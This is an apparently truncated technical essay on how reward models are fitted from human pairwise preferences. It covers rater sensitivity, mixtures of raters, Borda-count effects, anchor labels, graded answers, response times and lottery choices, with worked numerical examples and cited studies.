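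In step 2, $d$ is positive when a label agrees with the current scores and negative when it doesn't. For example, if a rater gives ten labels, all on pairs with a gap of 1, and agrees with the current scores eight times, then $\sum d = 8 - 2 = 6$. With the scores fixed and a starting sensitivity of 0, the updates give 1.20, 1.34 and 1.37, approaching $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, the log-odds of agreeing eight times in ten. In step 3, each label counts in proportion to $\beta_k^2\kappa$, so a random clicker has almost no influence on the scores. Labels from a rater with negative sensitivity count in reverse.

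Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood rises in every round and converges to a stationary point, which need not be the global maximum. They also prove that steps 2 and 3 come close to the best solution for that round, but only under narrow conditions. The theorem assumes scores between −0.1 and 0.1 and sensitivities of at most 1, so no rater would pick the better item more than 55% of the time. The proof also requires the number of labels to be on the order of the number of raters times the number of items. In FaceAge, the larger of their two real datasets, that product is 37 million, but there are only 250,249 labels.

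The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the method performs. In simulations with worker sensitivities spread evenly between −1 and 1, methods that estimated the sensitivities ranked items far better than the plain Bradley–Terry model. About half of those simulated workers were adversaries, a much worse workforce than a company would normally hire. With sensitivities between 0 and 1, the plain model did comparatively better, and the methods that estimated sensitivities lost some accuracy when labels were sparse.

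In the real datasets, workers judged which of two faces was older (FaceAge) or which of two passages was harder to read (Passage). Accuracy is the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Dataset | Labels per worker | Plain Bradley–Terry | BoRaEM | CrowdBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceAge | 61 | 79.01% | 79.21% | 79.17% |
| Passage | 19 | 68.04% | 69.59% | 70.02% |

The gain on FaceAge is only 0.2 points, probably in part because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until 44% of the workers were spammers, the plain model's ranking got much worse, while BoRaEM's held up well. So estimating sensitivities seems most useful when nobody has screened the raters. The paper evaluates only the order of the items, so it doesn't test whether the estimated gaps or sensitivities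 are the right size.

CrowdBT, which Xi Chen and three co-authors proposed in 2013, assumes instead that a rater reverses his choice with a fixed probability, however large the gap. A rater who picks the better response 73% of the time at a gap of 2 may have low sensitivity or may reverse 20% of his choices. If he has low sensitivity, he picks it 95% of the time at a gap of 6, but if he reverses choices, he never gets above 80%. Labels on very unequal pairs can therefore distinguish the two kinds of rater.

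With few labels per rater, separate estimates of each rater's sensitivity are noisy. *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling, which estimates calibration parameters for each rater and shrinks them towards values typical of the group. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) supports modelling the differences between raters when labels are plentiful. In a version of the model with normal noise, allowing for unequal reliability gives score estimates with lower large-sample variance than assuming equal reliability, provided the model of the raters is correct.

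### Pooling raters shrinks the gaps

Suppose two raters with sensitivities 0.5 and 2.5 label every pair equally often, and someone pools their labels. At a score gap of 1, the pooled choice probability is the average of 0.622 and 0.924, which is 0.773. Its log-odds are 1.23, whereas the average of the two raters' log-odds is 1.5. The difference grows with the gap:

| Score gap | Choice probability, β = 0.5 | Choice probability, β = 2.5 | Pooled probability | Pooled log-odds | Average of the two log-odds |
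|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.83 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2.76 | 6.00 |

At large gaps, the careful rater is almost always right, so nearly all the errors come from the careless one, and the pooled log-odds grow at roughly the careless rater's rate. A gap of 4 looks only 2.2 times as large as a gap of 1, so no single change of scale can correct both gaps. The pooled probabilities also don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, the pooled log-odds for the two steps add up to 2.45, but the pooled log-odds for A over C are 1.83.

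The order of the responses is preserved here because the same raters label every pair. It is less reliable if each rater labels different pairs. Suppose the careful rater compares A with B, whose scores differ by 1, and the careless one compares B with C, whose scores differ by 2. The observed log-odds are 2.5 and 1.0, so the smaller gap looks 2.5 times as large as the bigger one. People can differ this much in sensitivity. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found values from 0.45 to 2.70 among 25 people who compared the angles of bars, though judging angles is very different from judging chatbot answers.

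### When sensitivity depends on the question

Xing is mainly concerned with sensitivity that varies from one comparison to the next. An incoherent answer is easy to reject, but a fluent answer with a subtle error may get half the votes against a correct one because few raters notice the error. An even split can therefore mean that two responses are equally good or that their difference is hard to see, but under the Bradley–Terry model it always implies a small reward gap.

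Xing writes the log-odds as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(s_i - s_j), \qquad \beta_{ij} \ge 0,$$

where $\eta_{ij}$ is a default pull towards one response, such as a habit of picking whichever comes first. The motivation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people pay a cost for information and buy only as much as seems worthwhile. The harder a question is to evaluate, the lower $\beta_{ij}$ becomes. Xing treats the formula as a simplified description that the theory motivates, without claiming that it follows from the theory in general.

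Exact choice probabilities can't separate scores, sensitivities and defaults. For any scores $v$ and any sensitivities $\beta_{ij}$, the model reproduces every probability if the defaults are $\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$. Without defaults, the labels identify which response is better in each compared pair but not the size of the gap, because any scores that put the majority's choice ahead in every compared pair fit, with sensitivities $\beta_{ij} = \ell_{ij}/(v_i - v_j)$. In the earlier example, where A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit with sensitivities of 1.39 and 0.41. Scores of 100, 1 and 0 also fit, with sensitivities of 0.014 and 0.41.

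The Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply labels respond to small changes in the unknowns, shows the same problem. For one pair with gap $\Delta$, sensitivity $\beta$, no default and choice probability $q$, each label contributes

$$q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix} \beta^2 & \beta\Delta \\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so it provides information only about the product $\beta\Delta$, not about the two unknowns separately. Collecting a thousand labels on the pair multiplies the matrix by a thousand without changing its rank. Rater-specific sensitivities avoid this problem because each rater's sensitivity applies to many pairs and each pair's gap applies to many raters.

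The proposition is a worst case because it lets every pair have its own sensitivity, with no pattern across pairs. Attention presumably does follow patterns. If sensitivity depended only on the length of the responses, for example, pairs of similar length would share a sensitivity, and their labels would again give some information about relative gap sizes. But that information would depend on the assumption about length, which the pairwise labels could check only to a limited extent.

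Low sensitivity increases the number of labels needed, even when its value is known. Suppose the gap is either 1 or −1 and the task is to decide which, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. Xing's lower bound is 4 labels when the sensitivity is 1 and 82 when it is 0.2.

### A correct majority on every pair and a wrong ranking

Question-dependent sensitivity can also make the Bradley–Terry fit rank responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Raters compare all three pairs equally often, but they see the difference between B and C much more easily than the other two differences. The numbers below are for Xing's parameter $\varepsilon$ set to 0.4.

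| Pair | True gap | Sensitivity | Log-odds | Choice probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fit depends only on total wins, and B has more (0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28) than A (0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20) because it beats C so often, even though it loses to A. More labels would only make the wrong order look more certain. Leaving out the comparisons between B and C would put A first, so the ranking depends on which pairs are labelled.

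Data like these can be detected by summing the log-odds around closed loops of comparisons. If scores explain the log-odds, every such sum must be zero. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing proves that on a connected graph, some set of scores reproduces the probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

### The Chatbot Arena test

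Xing applied this criterion to 57,477 votes between 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept the pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group then had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that a set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder accounted for 4.2% of the total vote-weighted sum of squares.

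Chance alone produces some cyclic remainder, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 datasets from it. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations, with a 95th percentile of 3.5%. Under the fitted model, the probability of a remainder as large as the observed one was 0.008.

The result depends on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens the evidence to p = 0.06 on the same pairs, and including sparsely compared pairs weakens it further. Xing attributes this to dilution by uninformative votes, which is plausible, but a reader who prefers the half-win convention wouldn't reject the Bradley–Terry model at the 5% level.

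The votes also combine many people and many prompts. One pair of models may have been compared more often on coding questions and another on poetry, and by different people. Cycles could then appear even if every voter paid full attention. Xing makes this point too, and calls the finding consistent with the attention explanation but not unique evidence for it. The misfit is also small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise, when a single choice can carry at most one bit. Chatbot Arena scores may therefore predict most votes well but be unreliable for models that are nearly tied.

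### Raters who want different things

Yu and colleagues give a small example in which three judges disagree about what makes a good answer to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The one expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, while the two generalists do so only 15% of the time. If each judge contributes the same number of labels, the pooled labels favour B with probability 0.69, and collecting more labels from the same three judges strengthens that conclusion.

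Sensitivities don't help here, because all three judges in the example have a sensitivity of 1, and positive sensitivities can't reverse the order of two responses. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second term to each judge's scores for systematic disagreement with the panel's average. Their model can represent the expert's preference for A, but its consensus ranking still puts B first, because the consensus is by definition the average of the judges' scores, and most of these judges missed the bug. Giving the expert's view more weight requires information about who is an expert.

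If nobody recorded which rater gave which label, the pooled probabilities follow a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. With group $h$ making up a share $w_h$ of the labels,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_h w_h\, \sigma\big(s_i^{(h)} - s_j^{(h)}\big).$$

A mixture of raters usually doesn't follow a Bradley–Terry model, because the average of several logistic curves isn't a logistic curve in the differences between any single set of scores. The pooled raters with sensitivities of 0.5 and 2.5 were a mild example. Pooled preferences can even be cyclic. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, with a score gap of 2 between neighbours in each ranking. Two groups prefer A to B with probability 0.88, and the third with probability 0.02. The pooled probability is 0.59, and by symmetry B beats C and C beats A with the same probability. A single Bradley–Terry fit gives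 all three responses equal scores, as if the raters were indifferent, although every group has strong preferences.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit, and estimated an effective number of about 2.6 groups. On simulated data, their method recovered up to four groups well but did worse with five. Two groups with the same ranking but different sensitivities also form a mixture, so a second component doesn't necessarily mean that people hold different values.

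### Identifying the groups

Whether pairwise probabilities determine the groups depends on the number of groups and the number of responses compared. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that they do for two Bradley–Terry groups of unknown sizes when all pairs of at least five responses are compared. With $n$ responses, there are $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities and $2(n-1)+1$ unknowns, namely $n-1$ free scores for each group and the share of one group. Four responses are too few because they give 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and a computer calculation for five responses, then extended the result to larger numbers by induction.

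The result allows the two groups to swap names, and it is generic, meaning that it holds except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. The exceptions include a realistic case, in which two groups of equal size have exactly opposite scores. Since $\sigma(g) + \sigma(-g) = 1$, every pair then splits 50–50 however strongly the groups feel, as it would in an indifferent population. A real population is unlikely to match this case exactly, but one that comes close would need a very large number of labels to distinguish from an indifferent one. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open for three or more groups.

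*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to Qin and colleagues the more pessimistic result that pairwise preferences cannot identify types of annotators at all, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. That is right if the types can be anything, as the example of the two opposite camps shows, but too broad for exactly two Bradley–Terry groups, where Zhang and colleagues' result applies. In practice, the pessimistic result is closer to the truth for reward-model data, because one pair per prompt gives one probability, which infinitely many mixtures can match, and few projects collect accurate probabilities for all ten pairs among five responses to one prompt.

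Recording which rater gave each label helps more than refining the algebra. Raters in the camp that ranks the responses A–B–C tend to choose both A over B and B over C, while those in the other camp tend to reverse both choices. Several labels from each rater would reveal this pattern, even though each pair splits evenly overall. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier results on mixtures often relied on data grouped by rater, which carry more information than anonymous comparisons.

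### The Borda count

The Borda count, an old voting rule, scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to raters with different preferences ranks responses by their Borda counts if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, labels are unlimited and the scores can take any values. They add a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists.

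The proof is short without the penalty. At the maximum, each response's expected wins under the model equal its actual wins. Adding a tie of each response with itself, worth half a win, gives

$$\tfrac12 + \sum_{j \ne i} P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_{j} \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The right side is the same increasing function of $s_i$ for every response, so the response with more wins has the higher score. The penalty adds another increasing term, so the argument still holds.

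The Borda count can rank a response first even though most raters prefer another one. Suppose three raters rank the responses A–B–C and two rank them B–C–A, all without error. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for a total of 1.4, so the fit puts B first. Without C, it would put A first. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other responses were in the comparison, and in reward-model training those are the ones the developers happened to sample for the prompt.

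Borda counts also ignore how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average benefit by 1.2 units. But only 20% of labels favour including it, so the fit gives it a score 1.39 lower than leaving it out. They prove that for any procedure that turns anonymous comparisons into scores, even with unlimited comparisons, there is some population for which the scores order responses differently from average benefit. The fit does recover the order of average benefit if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions.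 The Pell Grant example fails that condition because the variation in benefit is concentrated on the response that mentions the grant.

Their experiment used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model had no input indicating which standard a rater had used, so it averaged the two.

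Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that return a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, response $i$ has mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$, and it beats $j$ with probability $\Phi\big((m_i - m_j)/\sqrt{v_i + v_j}\big)$. The scale is still a convention, but it doesn't affect the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. That share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share correctly indicates that the combined labels mix two standards.

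The two distributional models preferred harmful responses 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. Judging each response by the low end of its score distribution reduced that rate to 13.4% in the best case, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The labels helped show where raters' standards conflicted, but the researchers had to choose how to resolve the conflict.

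## Extra measurements that fix a scale

Choices between two responses identify reward gaps only in units of the rater's noise, and they identify even less if the noise changes from question to question. In the same session, raters can also judge a response against a fixed standard, say how much better one response is, let the software time them, or choose between gambles. Each kind of data has its own unit and depends on its own assumption.

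| Added data | What it identifies | Unit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements against two thresholds | Average and spread of each response's score | Distance between the thresholds | Raters apply the same thresholds to every response |
| Graded answers | Gap and noise separately for each pair | How large a difference counts as "much better" | "Much better" means the same on every question |
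| Response times | Speed of gathering evidence, separately from the amount a rater waits for | Noise in the evidence | The recorded time is decision time |
| Choices between lotteries | Ratios of value gaps, regardless of noise | Gap between two reference responses | Raters maximise expected utility |

### Anchor labels and the Gaussian reward model

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that Siththaranjan and colleagues also used to detect mixed standards. A rater's impression of response $i$ is normally distributed with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\omega_i$, so

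$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_i - m_j}{\sqrt{\omega_i^2 + \omega_j^2}}\right).$$

A response that divides opinion can have a large $\omega_i$, whereas the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by a smaller gap between scores. But multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change the fraction, and neither does adding a constant to every mean. Since raters compare responses only within a prompt, each prompt can have its own multiplier and constant. Even after both are fixed, a prompt with three responses has four unknowns and only three probabilities to determine them.

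Now suppose that raters also judge whether a single response exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". It exceeds $\tau_k$ with probability $q_k = \Phi\big((m-\tau_k)/\omega\big)$. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two linear equations,

$$m - \tau_1 = \omega z_1, \qquad m - \tau_2 = \omega z_2,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

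$$\omega = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + \omega z_1.$$

For example, if a response exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 0.9 and a threshold of 1 with probability 0.5, then $z_1 = 1.28$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the standard deviation is $1/1.28 = 0.78$ and the mean is 1.0. A single threshold would fix only the zero point, because all distances from it and all standard deviations could still grow by the same factor without changing the probabilities.

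The unit is now the distance between the thresholds. Labelling them 0 and 10 instead would give the same response a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 7.8.

The solution doesn't use the pairwise labels, so we can use them to check it. Suppose a second response to the same prompt exceeds the thresholds with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. Its mean is 0.38 and its standard deviation is 0.73, so raters should prefer the first response in 72% of comparisons between the two. If they actually choose it 90% of the time, something in the model is wrong. For example, raters may disagree about what counts as acceptable, which would inflate both estimated standard deviations but wouldn't affect side-by-side choices, because those involve no threshold.

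If the same thresholds apply to every prompt, anchor labels also remove each prompt's free constant. Raters would then have to hold a tax answer and a poem to equally demanding standards, and it isn't obvious what "equally demanding" means for two such different tasks.

### Anchors from machines and from experts

In their experiments with language models, Fang and colleagues took anchor labels from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and from two versions of DeepSeek-V4, which rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. They put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each source's scores, so the unit was the interquartile range of those scores. The theory treats an anchor label as a fresh draw from the same distribution of impressions that produces the preferences. A fixed machine score doesn't vary in that way, so the fitted spread may partly reflect how hard the machine's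 scores are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

The training loss was the usual pairwise loss plus 0.1 times the error in predicting which of the three bands a response fell into. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors, range over the three sources |
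|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 3 billion parameters | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, PPE-P, and accuracy did not always improve. With the 3-billion-parameter model and MultiPref data, Skywork anchors lowered accuracy to 56.3%, compared with 59.3% for the Bradley–Terry model.

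I don't think identification alone explains the RewardBench gains. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so its anchor labels also contain a lot of information about which responses are good, and none of the baselines received that information. A fairer comparison would have given the same anchor labels to a Bradley–Terry model. Still, the anchored models didn't simply copy their source, since one reached 83.1% with anchors from a DeepSeek model that scores 81.7%. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the means, so it doesn't measure whether the scale is right. The simulations are more direct evidence. Their anchor labels came from the true distribution, and the anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while the models trained only on pairs did not.

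Human ratings can also fix the scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compare pairs of them, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts' pairwise choices produced more consistent rankings than their ratings, with an agreement coefficient of 0.795 against 0.697, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers therefore took the order mainly from the comparisons and the scale from anchor paintings, whose ratings the experts agreed on. If $q$ is a painting's score from the comparisons, its final score is $1 + 4\sigma(aq+b)$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to match the anchor paintings' ratings.

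The unit is then a rating point as these experts use it. Zhao and colleagues computed the scores in two ways, with Elo updates and with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without. Anchoring itself causes some of that convergence, because both methods pull the same paintings towards the same targets. The comparison shows that the choice of method matters less with anchors, but an error in the ratings could still affect both sets of scores.

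### "Slightly better" and "much better"

On many labelling screens, raters mark how much better the preferred response is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. They couldn't choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

The usual statistical model for such answers is the ordered logit. The rater forms an impression of the difference between A and B, equal to the score gap $\Delta$ plus logistic noise of size $\mu$, and reports which band it falls into. With only two grades, and cut-offs at $-t$, 0 and $t$,

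$$P(\text{A better}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mu}\right), \qquad P(\text{A much better}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta - t}{\mu}\right),$$

where "A better" includes both grades. Multiplying $\Delta$, $\mu$ and $t$ by the same number changes nothing, so the answers don't provide an absolute scale. But $t$ can serve as the unit. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-odds of the two events, then $\ell_1 - \ell_2 = t/\mu$, and

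$$\mu = \frac{t}{\ell_1 - \ell_2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{t\,\ell_1}{\ell_1 - \ell_2}.$$

In the following example, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model gives both the same score gap of 0.41.

| Pair | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better | Noise (t = 1) | Gap (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 55% | 38% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
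| Second | 30% | 30% | 24% | 16% | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The second gap is 2.7 times as large as the first, but the raters' impressions of that pair are also much noisier. Graded answers can therefore separate a close pair from a noisy one, which simple choices can't do when every question has its own sensitivity.

This works only if "much better" requires the same difference on every question. A rater who uses the phrase often may have noisy impressions or may just use strong words, and his answers identify only the ratio $t/\mu$. The result also depends on why a question is hard. If raters overlook a subtle error, they may consistently perceive a small difference. Their answers then look like those for a near tie, and the formula gives a small gap.

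Annotators also struggle to agree on grades. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a weighted agreement coefficient was 0.489 for the raw answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the three most similar answers for each task, then removed tasks where even those were far apart and tasks whose answers averaged out to no preference. This filtering gives a cleaner training set but discards much of the disagreement that an ordered logit would use to estimate the noise.

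### What the grades do to the loss

The researchers then trained reward models with three losses on 6,766 pairs. Here $\Delta$ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and $g$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

| Loss | Formula for one label | RewardBench score | Score when starting from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 91.5 | 92.7 |
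| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - g)$ | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | $-g\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin and scaled losses use the grades, but neither is an ordered logit. The margin loss fixes each step between grades at one unit of log-odds, whereas an ordered logit would estimate the steps. The scaled loss counts one "much better" label as three "slightly better" labels. Suppose 80 of 100 raters call A much better and 20 call B slightly better. The scaled loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(240/20) = 2.48$, although the log-odds of choosing A are 1.39. So the scaled loss, which has the best RewardBench scores, produces gaps that are no longer the log-odds of choosing one response over the other. RewardBench can't detect this because it tests only which response gets the higher reward.

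The same annotators had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. A model trained to predict those ratings scored 93.0, and its rewards mostly stayed within that range, so a reward of 3 could be read as "mostly helpful". Rewards from the best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on the benchmark's responses. But the ratings were coarse, and annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating.

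Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose a different reading, in which a grade is an estimate of a population share. They would instruct annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The label $Z$ is then 0.75, and the loss is

$$-Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest at a gap of $\log 3 = 1.10$ if every label on the pair is 0.75. The unit is still the noise in ordinary choices.

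Liu and colleagues assume that the graded labels average out to the true share of people who prefer A. If that share is 80% and the options are "better", "same" and "worse", annotators must answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40%, or give some other mixture with the same average. They prove that, under this assumption, graded and simple labels have the same expected loss for every reward model. The grades therefore provide no new identifying information, but they can reduce the sampling error.

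This helps when labels are scarce, but only if annotators follow the instruction. In ordinary language, everyone might agree that a response with one fewer typo is "slightly better". 100% of the population would then prefer it, so reading the label as 75% makes the estimated score gap far too small.

### Response times

People usually take longer over close choices. The drift-diffusion model from psychology explains this by supposing that raters accumulate noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards A at an average speed $v$, with random fluctuations whose standard deviation after one second is $\gamma$. The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches $a$ and B when it reaches $-a$.

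To find the choice probability $p$, let $X$ be the evidence and $k = 2v/\gamma^2$. Before any decision, the average of $e^{-kX}$ stays at 1, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. The same average must hold at the moment of decision, so

$$p\,e^{-ka} + (1-p)\,e^{ka} = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = ka = \frac{2av}{\gamma^2}.$$

If the drift is proportional to the score gap, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For the mean decision time $T$, note that the evidence has moved $vT$ on average by the time of the decision. Its average final position is also $ap - a(1-p)$, so

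$$T = \frac{a(2p-1)}{v}.$$

Choices alone determine only the product $av/\gamma^2$. With mean times as well, and $\gamma$ set to 1, the log-odds $\ell$ give

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\ell\,(2p-1)}{2T}}, \qquad a = \frac{\ell}{2v}.$$

Suppose two raters both choose A 80% of the time, but one takes 2 seconds on average and the other takes 8. The faster rater has a drift $v$ of 0.46 and a decision threshold $a$ of 1.52, while the slower rater has a drift of 0.23 and a threshold of 3.04. The slower rater gathers evidence half as fast and waits for twice as much of it. Doubling $v$, $a$ and the diffusion noise $\gamma$ together would leave both the choices and the times unchanged, so drift and threshold are measured relative to the noise.

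Response times therefore separate a rater's caution from the speed at which evidence arrives, but they don't show why it arrives slowly. The two responses may be nearly equal, or the rater may not see what separates them. An even split after quick decisions suggests that raters didn't look for long, while slow decisions fit both a near tie and a well-hidden flaw.

The decision time in the formulas must also exclude time spent reading and clicking. If one of the first rater's two seconds was spent reading, the drift would be 0.64 instead of 0.46. For two long chatbot answers, reading could take up most of the recorded time.

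Xing also examined response times in the bar-comparison experiment, in which people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target. Mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the gap was zero to 1.4 seconds when it was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size.

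The figure for choices is so low partly by design, because either bar was equally likely to be the closer one. Repeated choices on the same pair would still show the gap in noise units. The 0.035 bits is also small. Even if the information from separate trials simply added up, one bit would take about 29 trials. The task was also perceptual, and people judging angles don't have to read two essays or decide what they value, so the relation between time and gap may be much weaker for chatbot answers.

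Kaufmann and colleagues tested the idea on such answers. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times within groups, such as one annotator's labels, so that slow reading isn't mistaken for indecision. It trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to comparisons the annotator made faster. For a comparison in a group by itself, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss. In larger groups, the fitted gaps also depend on how reliably the times order the comparisons, so the noise in choices alone no longer sets their unit.

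In simulations where shorter response times indicated larger gaps, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% as much data. Response times performed poorly on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers, perhaps because the recorded time included grading the preference and writing a justification. Using the workers' own "slight" and "clear" grades raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

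Agreement among the four workers who judged each pair worked best, with a gain of 3.0 points. But agreement summarizes repeated pairwise labels, which already identify score gaps in units of the noise. At least in this dataset, asking more people to judge the same pair was more useful than timing them.

### Choices between lotteries

Kaufmann and colleagues motivate their work with a choice between a risky action, usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe but mediocre one. Such choices can also serve as the measurement. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C. Offer him either B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. If he maximises expected utility and is indifferent between the two, then

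$$u(B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C).$$

Setting $u(C) = 0$ and $u(A) = 1$ gives $u(B) = p$. Repeating this for other responses determines all the utilities up to an additive constant and a unit, here the gap between A and C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of expected utility on choices of this kind in the 1940s.

Noise affects this answer differently from ordinary comparisons. A careless rater switches from B to the lottery more gradually as $p$ rises, but he still picks each half the time at the same value of $p$, provided he has no separate habit of choosing the certain option. Finding that value takes choices at several probabilities, and more choices if the rater is erratic.

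The result also shows whether Bradley–Terry scores measure value. In the example with scores of 1.79 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C, B is 23% of the way from C to A. If the scores are proportional to utility, the rater should be indifferent at $p = 0.23$. If he is indifferent at 0.6 instead, the scores may still predict his choices between responses, but they don't measure how much he values them. This could happen if the difference between A and B were much easier to see than the difference between B and C.

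The method's main weakness is that it assumes raters maximize expected utility. People often overvalue certainty, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953, and this would make B look more valuable than it is. A 23% chance of getting a particular chatbot answer is also a strange thing to value.

Lotteries don't give different people a common unit either. In the college-admissions example, lotteries could measure each user's gain or loss from reading about the Pell Grant relative to the gap between two reference answers, such as a clear one and a useless one. But adding the results across users would require assuming that this gap matters equally to everyone.

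## When no finite estimate exists

The gap between two scores can be identified and still have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, as when raters compare A with B several times and choose A every time. Any finite gap reported for such a pair comes from the software's stopping rule or from something added to the labels, such as a prior or a penalty.

### The condition of Zermelo and Ford

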